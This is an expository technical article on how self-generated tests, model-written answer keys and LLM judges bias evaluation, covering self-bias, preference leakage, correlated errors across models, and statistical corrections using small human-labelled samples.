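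Two models that are both right 80% of the time can score differently on answer keys they wrote themselves. The first answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time and repeats its wrong answer to each of the other 20, so it scores 100%. The second has an 80% chance of giving the right answer each time it is asked a question and a 20% chance of giving one particular wrong answer. Its answer and its key are both right 64% of the time and share the same mistake 4% of the time, so it scores 68%. A model's own key can therefore make it look better or worse than it is, and it hides the mistakes the model makes consistently.

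Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, prove that models do better on average with their own keys than with one another's. They compare the average score of T models on their own keys with their average score when the key comes from a randomly chosen model in the group, possibly the same one. The first average exceeds the second by

(1/2T²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))²,

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that model i gives the answer y. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities.

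The proof allows an individual model to score lower on its own answer key than on another model's. Suppose one model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, while a second is always right. The first scores 52% on its own key and 60% on the second model's key. The second scores 100% on its own key and 60% on the first model's. The two models average 76% on their own keys and 60% on each other's.

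### The size of the advantage

Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests, then compared scores on these tests with scores on tests written by people. A model may write easier questions than people do, so instead of comparing raw scores, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. *Self-bias* is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human test. For example, if a model scores 84% on its own test, where the reference models average 70%, the ratio is 1.2. If it scores 66% on the human test, where they average 60%, the ratio is 1.1, and the self-bias is 0.1.

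The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old.

The human tests were an imperfect standard because some models had probably seen the questions during training. A statistical check found signs of this for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. A model that has seen the questions does unusually well on the human test, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is. Its high score also raises the reference average on that test, which makes the other models' self-bias look larger.

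To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time.

| Possible cause | Questions | Answer key | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong answers in the key | written by people | the model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| choice of questions | the model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini's | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| style of writing | written by people, reworded by the model | people's | 0.021 | 0.006 |
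| all causes together | the model's | the model's | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong answers in the key have the largest of the three effects, accounting for 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. In mathematics the sum is a third larger than the whole self-bias, so the effects must overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide.

For the second row, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators because having people rewrite and answer so many questions was impractical. Its mistakes may have affected that figure. They did not affect the figure for wrong answers, which compares the model's key with a human key for the same questions.

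### Mixing tests from several models

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, also called *SILENCER*, combines tests written by several models. The models first pool their lists of topics, so that no model writes only about its strongest topics. A randomly chosen model then rewords each question. Next, each model receives the other models' answers to its questions and may correct its answer key. Finally, a program draws questions from all the tests, taking more from those whose results agree best with the combined test's results. It recalculates these shares until they stop changing.

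The combined tests gave results much closer to those of the human tests. Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, the average correlation between models' scores on the generated and human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 is perfect agreement. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing the tests, so that only a small share of the questions favoured any one model. In mathematics, the new topics, rewording and corrected answer keys together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests in equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and adjusting the shares lowered it further, to 0.014.

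Many answers in the keys are still wrong. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the answers correct before the models consulted one another and 89.2% afterwards. Mixing tests treats the models more equally, but it does not correct a mistake that most of them make. It could even make the problem worse, because a test with the right answer would agree less with the combined test and so lose some of its share in it.

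### Models that also grade the answers

Some tasks have no single correct answer. Many different translations of a sentence may be equally good, for example, so someone has to grade each one. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written.

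The table shows each model's average rank, where 1 is best and ties are possible.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two, so a negative number means the model favours itself. Gemini's self-bias is 1.22 − 1.48, or −0.26.

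MetricX-QE, a separate program that scores translations, also graded the same texts, to separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it. Self-bias was −0.26 for Gemini when it did its own grading and −0.12 when MetricX-QE did it. The corresponding values were −0.29 and −0.24 for GPT, and −0.55 and −0.09 for Claude. Most of Claude's advantage thus came from its grading, while most of GPT's came from its texts.

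A model can gain from writing the test texts because it repeats itself in languages it knows poorly. In 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba, and 6% of GPT's, the same short sequences of words recurred at least ten times. The model that wrote such a text translated it better than the other models. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts, the bias from test writing was smaller than with the 50 least varied. It was −0.20 instead of −0.30 for GPT, and it disappeared for Claude.

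In one version of the experiment, the models wrote a reference translation along with each text. This led them to write texts they could translate more easily. Gemini's average error score on its own Bemba texts was 8.5 when it wrote only the text and 2.7 when it also had to supply the translation. A model that must answer its own test questions may therefore avoid the ones it finds hard, which are the most useful to include.

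The bias was much weaker when the models knew the language well. It was at most 0.15 in either direction when they wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, and Gemini showed none on Kurdish texts. In a second task, where the models answered general user requests, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English but clear self-bias in Bemba. GPT ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in both languages.

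Nobody checked these rankings against human judgements of the same translations. Each model's judgements were compared with those of two other models, which are also biased. Still, at most one of the three can be the best translator overall, so at least two of the first-place rankings must be wrong as measures of overall quality.

### Judges that favour related models

A model can also favour another model that was trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared students in pairs, picking the better answer to each question.

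The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge picks its own student as the winner 60% of the time and the other judge's student 40% of the time, the score is 20%. With Mistral-7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, the score was 23.6%.

The effect became weaker as the judge and the author of the training answers became less closely related.

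| Judge and author of the training answers | Preference leakage |
|---|---|
| the same model | 23.6% |
| the author had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| the same company's older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

Not every pair of judges showed the effect. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 it was close to zero with both kinds of student.

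When Li and colleagues asked the judges to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their origin. In a later experiment, another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, and leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, and stronger on writing and programming.

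Newer models differ in how they grade their own work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and teaching assistants' feedback lower. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 rated their own reasoning lower than the other judges did, while several other models rated theirs higher. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family. A tester therefore cannot correct for self-bias by subtracting a standard amount.

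### Models that train on problems they set themselves

Some developers let a model write problems, label them with its own answers and train on the result. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one language model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics problems. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.

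If p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match the label, the Challenger receives the reward

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems that resemble one another. The reward is highest when five of the ten answers agree and zero when all ten do. After training the Challenger, the program has it write 8,000 problems and keeps those where between three and seven of the Solver's answers match the label. It then trains the Solver to give the majority answer to these problems, and the cycle starts again.

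Huang and colleagues want problems at the edge of the Solver's ability because they expect the Solver to learn most from them. But the Solver's majority answer is also least reliable on these problems. The filter removes some problems that are far too hard, where hardly any answers agree. It also removes easy ones, whose labels are the most likely to be right.

The labels became less accurate as the problems grew harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By this measure, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. To check that the problems were harder, they tested one fixed version of the Solver on them. Its accuracy fell from 59% on the first round's problems to 47% on the third's.

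In another check, which used Gemini's answers as the correct ones, label accuracy fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds. Accuracy fell steeply in both checks, but the exact levels are uncertain because the difference between the checks may come from the samples or from mistakes by GPT-4o and Gemini.

The table gives the results of the second check for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the model's average score on established mathematics tests, which was 42.6 before training. The last two columns show the results when a single model both set and solved the problems.

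| Round | Two models: correct labels | Two models: test score | One model: correct labels | One model: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

The model kept improving for three rounds, even though about half of the labels were wrong by the third. Labels that are far too inaccurate for a test can evidently still be useful for training. When one model both wrote and answered the questions, the labels were worse in every round than with separate models, and the test score fell after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

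They do not think that wrong labels alone explain the later decline. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, started to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while the larger one kept improving until fewer than half of its labels were right. Another possible cause is that a model trained only on its own output gradually loses variety. Either way, the decline was visible only because the established tests had answers that did not come from the model. The Solver's agreement with its own labels could not have revealed it, because the program selects problems to keep that agreement between 30% and 70%.

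### Answers from a program or a proof

For some questions, a computer can work out the answer without relying on the model's predictions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one model sets coding tasks and learns to solve them. For example, the model writes a short program and an input, then tries to predict the output. The system runs the program to get the correct answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that this step checks each task before the model trains on it. The model still chooses the questions, so it can leave out whole areas, but its wrong predictions cannot enter the answer key.

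Correct labels did not always lead to better training. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, *Absolute Zero* raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 46.4, while R-Zero raised it to 49.9 even though many of its labels were wrong. R-Zero trained the model on mathematics problems and *Absolute Zero* trained it on code, which probably explains much of the difference.

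Running a program gives the correct answer only if the question is what that program does. If the program is a model's own attempt at a task, tests that the model writes afterwards can mark the program's faulty behaviour as correct, as other tests generated from existing code do. Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than the rate for tests generated independently.

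In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can take the place of the running program. The model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. The result does not depend on how confident the model is or whether the same model wrote both. The remaining risk is that the question is mistranslated from ordinary language. If the formal theorem differs from the question the tester had in mind, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

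### Models' questions with outside answers

If wrong answer keys cause most of the self-bias, models should have little advantage on questions they wrote when the keys come from another source. Three projects from 2026 tested this prediction with newer models, and their results mostly support it.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a given software version satisfies a requirement such as "later than 1.2". Three families of models proposed 60 questions each, and 60 more came from official software tests. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and had two independently written programs answer each question. They kept only the questions on which the programs agreed.

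No model did significantly better on its own family's questions than on other families' questions. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, 10 percentage points, but with so few questions this could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly worse on its own questions, answering 70% correctly, compared with 84% of the others. In *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis, GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on cases it had generated and 36.7% and 36.0% on cases from two other models.

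*OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,266 questions about wine, most of which language models wrote from facts in registries, journals and Wikipedia. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 percentage points higher on questions that an Anthropic model had written than on the rest. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on questions that a Google model had written.

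Google's questions were harder for every model, which explains Google's negative result. Anthropic's questions were easier only for Anthropic's own models. Khudov attributes this to traces of style that remained after rewording. The gap is much larger than the effect of style in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of questions may also have contributed.

Answers from outside sources also need checking. All 16 model configurations in Khudov's evaluation failed the same 97 questions. Khudov removed 54 of these for defects such as a wrong official answer or duplicate options, and another 9 after a review of borderline cases.

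The software questions also show how a model's own answer key could have hidden its errors. Under Python's rules, version 2 satisfies the requirement "==2.0.*" because a missing number counts as zero. GPT-5.1 got all 26 questions of this kind and a closely related kind wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 got them all right. If GPT-5.1 had also written the key, it would probably have scored close to 100% on these questions instead of zero.

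A key based on several models' answers would have exposed that mistake only if the other models had outvoted GPT-5.1. For some questions, no such majority existed. In Cargo, Rust's package manager, the requirement ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, but the models commonly accepted 1.0.5. All six scored about 60% on 27 questions involving this rule, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. A key that combined their answers would probably have contained the same mistake.

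## Labels from other models and from small human samples

Combining the answers of several models does not reveal a mistake they all make. But when two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and a tester can find these cases without knowing the correct answers. Software engineers call this *differential testing*, in which they run the same input through several programs written for the same purpose, such as C compilers, and compare the results.

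### Two classifiers that disagree

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied differential testing to neural networks. Their tool, also called DeepXplore, starts from an unlabelled image that several networks all assign to the same class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the image step by step to increase

Σₖ pₖ(c) − a·pⱼ(c),

where pₖ(c) is the confidence of network k in class c, the sum covers all networks except j, and a is a weight. The first part keeps the other networks' answer at c, while the second pushes network j towards a different answer. The search also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It stops when the networks disagree.

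DeepXplore found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreements for each of three ImageNet networks, using 2,000 seeds per run. In another test, a network for self-driving cars steered left on one road image, but steered right, into a guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly.

The number of disagreements sets a minimum for the number of mistakes. Suppose two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, with error rates e₁ and e₂, give different answers for a share d of the inputs. If every input has one correct label, at least one answer is wrong in each of these cases, so

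e₁ + e₂ ≥ d,

and at least one of the classifiers has an error rate of d/2 or more. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 images, for example, one of them is wrong on at least 30. The calculation is the same as for two variants of one image, but here both classifiers receive the same image, so no alteration can give them different true labels.

Where the two classifiers agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by at most d. If the tester knows that f₁ misclassifies 1% of these images, f₂ must misclassify between 5% and 7%. Without such knowledge, the tester can't rule out that both classifiers are wrong about nearly all the images.

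Suppose classifiers f₁ and f₂ disagree on 60 of 1,000 images. People only have to label those 60 to find out which classifier is more accurate on the full set, because any mistake on the other 940 is one that both make. If f₁ is right on 45 of the 60, f₂ on 10 and neither on 5, then f₂ makes 35 more mistakes than f₁, although the total for each is still unknown.

### Mistakes that both classifiers make

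Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. They do not consider this a significant problem, because developers mostly build and train networks independently. But their own networks were not very independent. The three classifiers for digits were all versions of LeNet and learned from the same 60,000 images. The three driving networks were variants of one Nvidia design and also shared their training data.

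Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, object that the same experts may have built all the available networks, using the same techniques and making the same errors. They also observe that the method passed some inputs on which all the networks made similar mistakes, and reported some correct results as failures.

The more alike two networks are, the harder it is to find an input on which they differ. Pei and colleagues compared a digit classifier with versions of itself trained on slightly different data. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search took an average of 257 steps to find an input that the two networks classified differently. It took 616 steps when the sets differed by 100 images, and found no such input in 1,000 steps when they differed by a single image.

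Differences in the training labels can be especially useful. In another experiment, the researchers trained one network on correct labels and a second on data in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. They searched for images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then looked for similar images in the training data. They found 95.6% of the mislabelled images this way. If both networks had been trained on the faulty labels, the researchers would have found far fewer such disagreements.

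Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models are wrong together. Jana was also one of the researchers behind DeepXplore. If ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, the share of inputs that both get wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose f₁ is wrong on 5% of the inputs and f₂ on 10%, and there are only two possible answers, so two wrong answers always match. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.5% of the inputs, and f₂ exposes 90% of f₁'s mistakes by disagreeing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2.5%, and f₂ exposes about half. In the worst case, f₂ repeats every mistake f₁ makes, so it exposes none of them.

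In one study, 15 open language models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. In one part of the study, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families and 0.36 between models from the same family. But the two models in a mixed pair still both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate of shared false acceptances ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a tester gains more from finding an accurate second model than from choosing one by its family.

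Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

### More accurate models and larger panels

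More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

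The study treated the official answers as correct. Some of the agreement between strong models may therefore come from questions where the official answer was wrong and both models were right. This could also partly explain why agreement increased with accuracy, since wrong official answers account for a larger share of a good model's apparent errors.

Other kinds of automatic grader can share errors with language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with one such kind, decision models. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when their instructions included warnings about its known weaknesses. Possible causes include shared training data and disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades, but the data do not show which were responsible.

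Asking one model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), small juries of language models voted on which of two answers was better. When all of a jury's votes came from one Qwen3 model, the correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

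A standard formula gives a rough idea of what such votes are worth. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their votes is about as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together provided only about two independent votes, which would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44.

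### Estimating accuracy from three or more classifiers

If the errors really are independent, a tester can work out the accuracy of three classifiers just from how often they agree. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, develop this method for tasks with two classes. The simplest case has two equally common classes and classifiers that err equally often on both. If two classifiers have accuracies q₁ and q₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

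a₁₂ = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

This is the same as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1).

Three classifiers give three such equations, and the tester can solve them for the three accuracies. For the first classifier,

(2q₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of the inputs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2q₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first classifier's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

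Jaffe and colleagues extend this to classes of unequal size and to classifiers that make more mistakes on one class than on the other. If the tester does not know how common each class is, they can estimate it from the outputs of three classifiers at a time, but then the errors must be independent across all three and not just between pairs. The error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled inputs.

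The agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, because the classifiers would agree with one another equally often if they all reversed their answers. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, point out the same problem and solve it by assuming that most classifiers do better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for ordinary data, but less safe for images that a search has selected because they confuse classifiers.

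Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose all three classifiers misread the same 10% of the inputs, drawn equally from both classes, and behave as before on the rest. Their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, because they always agree on the inputs they all misread. The table shows the results the method would then give.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
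| first | 81% | 90% |
| second | 72% | 83% |
| third | 63% | 74% |

The method counts most of the shared mistakes as correct answers. More unlabelled inputs would only make the tester more certain of the wrong figures. The ranking is still correct in this example, but it could be wrong if two of the classifiers share errors that the third does not make.

Facts about the classes can expose some of these mistakes. Platanios and colleagues studied a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as "city", "animal" and "cat". Nothing is both a city and an animal, and every cat is an animal. If a phrase is classified as both a city and an animal, at least one of those labels is wrong, even if all the classifiers for each category agree. On four datasets, their method's accuracy estimates were within a few percent of the true values. Contradictions like this can't occur with a digit classifier,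 because it always outputs exactly one digit.

A small number of labelled examples can also help. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones. Its method uses the confidences of several classifiers to estimate how likely each unlabelled example is to belong to each class. It then recalculates the typical confidences within each class, repeats both steps, and scores each classifier against the estimated labels. On tasks such as predicting hospital admissions and recognising toxic comments, this gave 5.1 times less error than using the labelled examples alone.

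In that study the labelled and unlabelled examples came from the same source. A tester with a generated suite would therefore need labels for a random sample of the generated inputs, since labels for the original images would not be enough.

### When the judge is weaker than the models

Testers often use a single strong language model as a *judge*, which supplies the answer key or marks other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge makes the same mistake. They also found that judges underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

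Using a judge model's answers as the key can rank other models in exactly the wrong order. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) consider a two-answer task and a group of models that correctly answer every question the judge does, and more. If the judge's answers serve as the key, the best model gets the lowest score (Proposition 1).

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, model A on 85 and model B on 95. Both models match the judge on the 80 questions it gets right. On the other 20, a model matches the judge only when the model is also wrong, which happens 15 times for A and 5 times for B. Scored against the judge's answers, A therefore gets 95 and B gets 85.

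The proposition describes an extreme case, but Dorner and colleagues found a milder version among real models. They used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank the ten best models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The resulting order differed greatly from the order under the official answers, though it was not fully reversed.

Even if 95% of a judge's verdicts on each model are right, a model's measured score can be 5 percentage points too high or too low. Such a judge could rank two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differed by nearly 10 points, and the best models often differ by only one or two.

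### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

A small human sample can show how far the judge's scores are off. Suppose people label n randomly chosen inputs, and the judge labels these and another N. Let s be 1 if the classifier's output is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let s̃ be 1 if the output matches the judge's label and 0 if it does not. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the classifier's accuracy as

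(1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ).

The first sum covers the N inputs that only the judge labelled. The second covers the n inputs that people also labelled, and measures how much the judge underrates or overrates the classifier.

For example, suppose a classifier matches the judge's labels on 88% of 10,000 generated images. People then label another 200. The classifier is right on 184 of these (92%) according to the human labels and on 174 (87%) according to the judge's. The judge's labels understate the classifier's accuracy by 5 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 88% + 5% = 93%.

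The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it would be right on average if the tester repeated the procedure many times. On average, the first sum gives the score under the judge's labels, and the second gives the true accuracy minus that score, so adding them cancels the judge's score and leaves the true accuracy. This works however bad the judge is, as long as the human labels are correct and the 200 images are a random sample of the suite.

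But a single estimate can still be too high or too low by chance, and its variance is

(1/N) Var(s̃) + (1/n) Var(s − s̃).

A huge number of machine labels makes the first part tiny but leaves the second part unchanged. Suppose the judge's verdicts in the example differed from the human labels on 18 of the 200 images, because it failed 14 correct outputs and passed 4 incorrect ones. The corrected estimate would then have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the 200 human labels alone, so adding 10,000 machine labels would make the estimate slightly less precise.

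The tester can avoid this by giving the corrected estimate a weight w and the people's own estimate a weight of 1 − w. Any fixed weight keeps the result unbiased, and the best one is

w = Cov(s, s̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(s̃)),

where the *covariance*, Cov(s, s̃), measures how strongly the true and the judged scores vary together. In the example w is about 0.43, and the combined estimate is 92.4% with a standard error of 1.6. The 200 human labels are now as useful as about 280 would be without the judge.

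### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted estimate, as long as it uses only the scores and ignores the content of the inputs. Even with unlimited machine labels, the judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is now the correlation between s and s̃. Their main result concerns a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers. In that case ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels that the tester needs.

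Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the inputs and the judge's verdicts are also wrong on 5%. The most useful such judge would catch every real failure and err only by failing correct answers. It would report failures on 10% of the inputs, and half of these reports would be false. The formula gives ρ² = 0.47, so each human label would be worth about 1.9. Such a judge narrows down where the failures are, but people still have to find out what share of the reports is real.

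The theorem requires a random sample of human labels and a simple right-or-wrong score for each answer. It also compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, which can differ from the judge's own accuracy on the task. On a question with four options, a judge that chooses the wrong answer can still correctly fail a model that chose a different wrong answer. For some tasks, checking an answer is also much easier than finding it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit rises from two to four.

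In experiments with MMLU and with MT-Bench, a test in which experts compare chatbots' answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Gains on MMLU were often far smaller. Using the judge's confidence in each answer instead of a simple yes or no helped somewhat, but the gain still stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are several generations old, but the limit is a mathematical result, so it also applies to newer ones.

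### A model that judges itself

Suppose the classifier under test also acts as the judge. Its output always matches its own label, so s̃ is 1 for every input. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the judge sometimes fails a correct answer and sometimes fails a wrong one. But the result is easy to derive from the estimate itself. The first sum is always 1, and the second is the average of s − 1 over the human sample. Together they give

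1 + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − 1) = (1/n) Σ sⱼ,

which is just the accuracy on the inputs that people labelled. A constant score cannot vary together with anything, so its covariance with the true score is zero. The tester could add a million self-labelled inputs and would not save a single human label.

A near copy of the classifier is almost as useless. In the earlier example, a network trained on f's outputs repeats 45 of f's 50 mistakes in 1,000 images. If it labels the other five images correctly and agrees with f everywhere else, 95.5% of its verdicts on f are right, but ρ² is only about 0.1. Combining those verdicts with 100 human labels would then be about as informative as having 110 human labels alone.

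### Correcting a judge's known biases

Instead of treating the judge as a black box, a tester can estimate how often it makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the judge reports a share t of the real failures and a share u of the correct outputs as failures. If the classifier's true error rate is e, the judge reports failures on a share te + u(1 − e) of all inputs. The tester can solve this for e:

e = (r − u) / (t − u),

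where r is the share of reported failures. If r is 12%, t is 80% and u is 5%, the true error rate is 9.3%. If u is really 7%, however, the answer drops to 6.8%, so small mistakes in these rates matter a great deal. For a classifier that judges itself, r, t and u are all zero and the formula has no answer.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) makes the method more stable by limiting t and u to ranges that the human labels support. This reduces the random error but can introduce a small bias, so the proof by Dorner and colleagues, which requires an unbiased estimate, does not apply. The gains are still modest. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when it grouped inputs by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately.

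Some biases are impossible to estimate from the judge's verdicts alone. Many language models, for example, favour longer answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, examine a common method for removing such a preference. It assumes that the chance of the judge choosing answer A over answer B depends on

(qₐ − q_b) + c(xₐ − x_b),

where q is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a brief one, and c is the strength of the judge's preference for elaborate answers. If we add 2 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract 2 from c, the result is the same for every pair. The comparisons therefore fit a fair judge of good elaborate answers as well as they fit a biased judge of mediocre ones.

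In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about c. To produce a result, the method assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average than brief ones. The correction helped when this assumption held, but it could make the ranking worse when elaborate answers were better.

A tester can check the assumption with a few trusted labels. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if it improves agreement with human labels on a small sample. In 6,000 trials with ten or more labels, this check never led them to apply the correction wrongly, although they estimate that this could happen up to 6% of the time.

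The tester can also write the same content in a brief and an elaborate version. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any preference between them must come from the judge. This metamorphic relation provides the information that the other comparisons lack. In one such test, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time.

Across 15 judges, this bias was strong in several cheap models and absent in the best ones. For five of the cheap models, the correction raised the ranking's recall of the five best answers by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for the best models.

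### Which inputs people should check

When people have time to check only part of a test suite, checking just the reported failures removes the false alarms but cannot reveal mistakes that the suite counts as passes. In the earlier example of a suite with 10,000 inputs, the classifier made 248 mistakes, but 150 of them matched wrong labels, so the suite counted them as passes. It reported 148 failures, of which 98 were real. The table compares three ways to use people's time on this suite. The standard error shows how far a typical estimate is from the truth through chance alone.

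| Inputs that people label | Number | Average estimate of the error rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| all reported failures | 148 | 0.98% | 0 |
| random inputs | 648 | 2.48% | 0.6 points |
| all reported failures and 500 random passes | 648 | 2.48% | 0.5 points |

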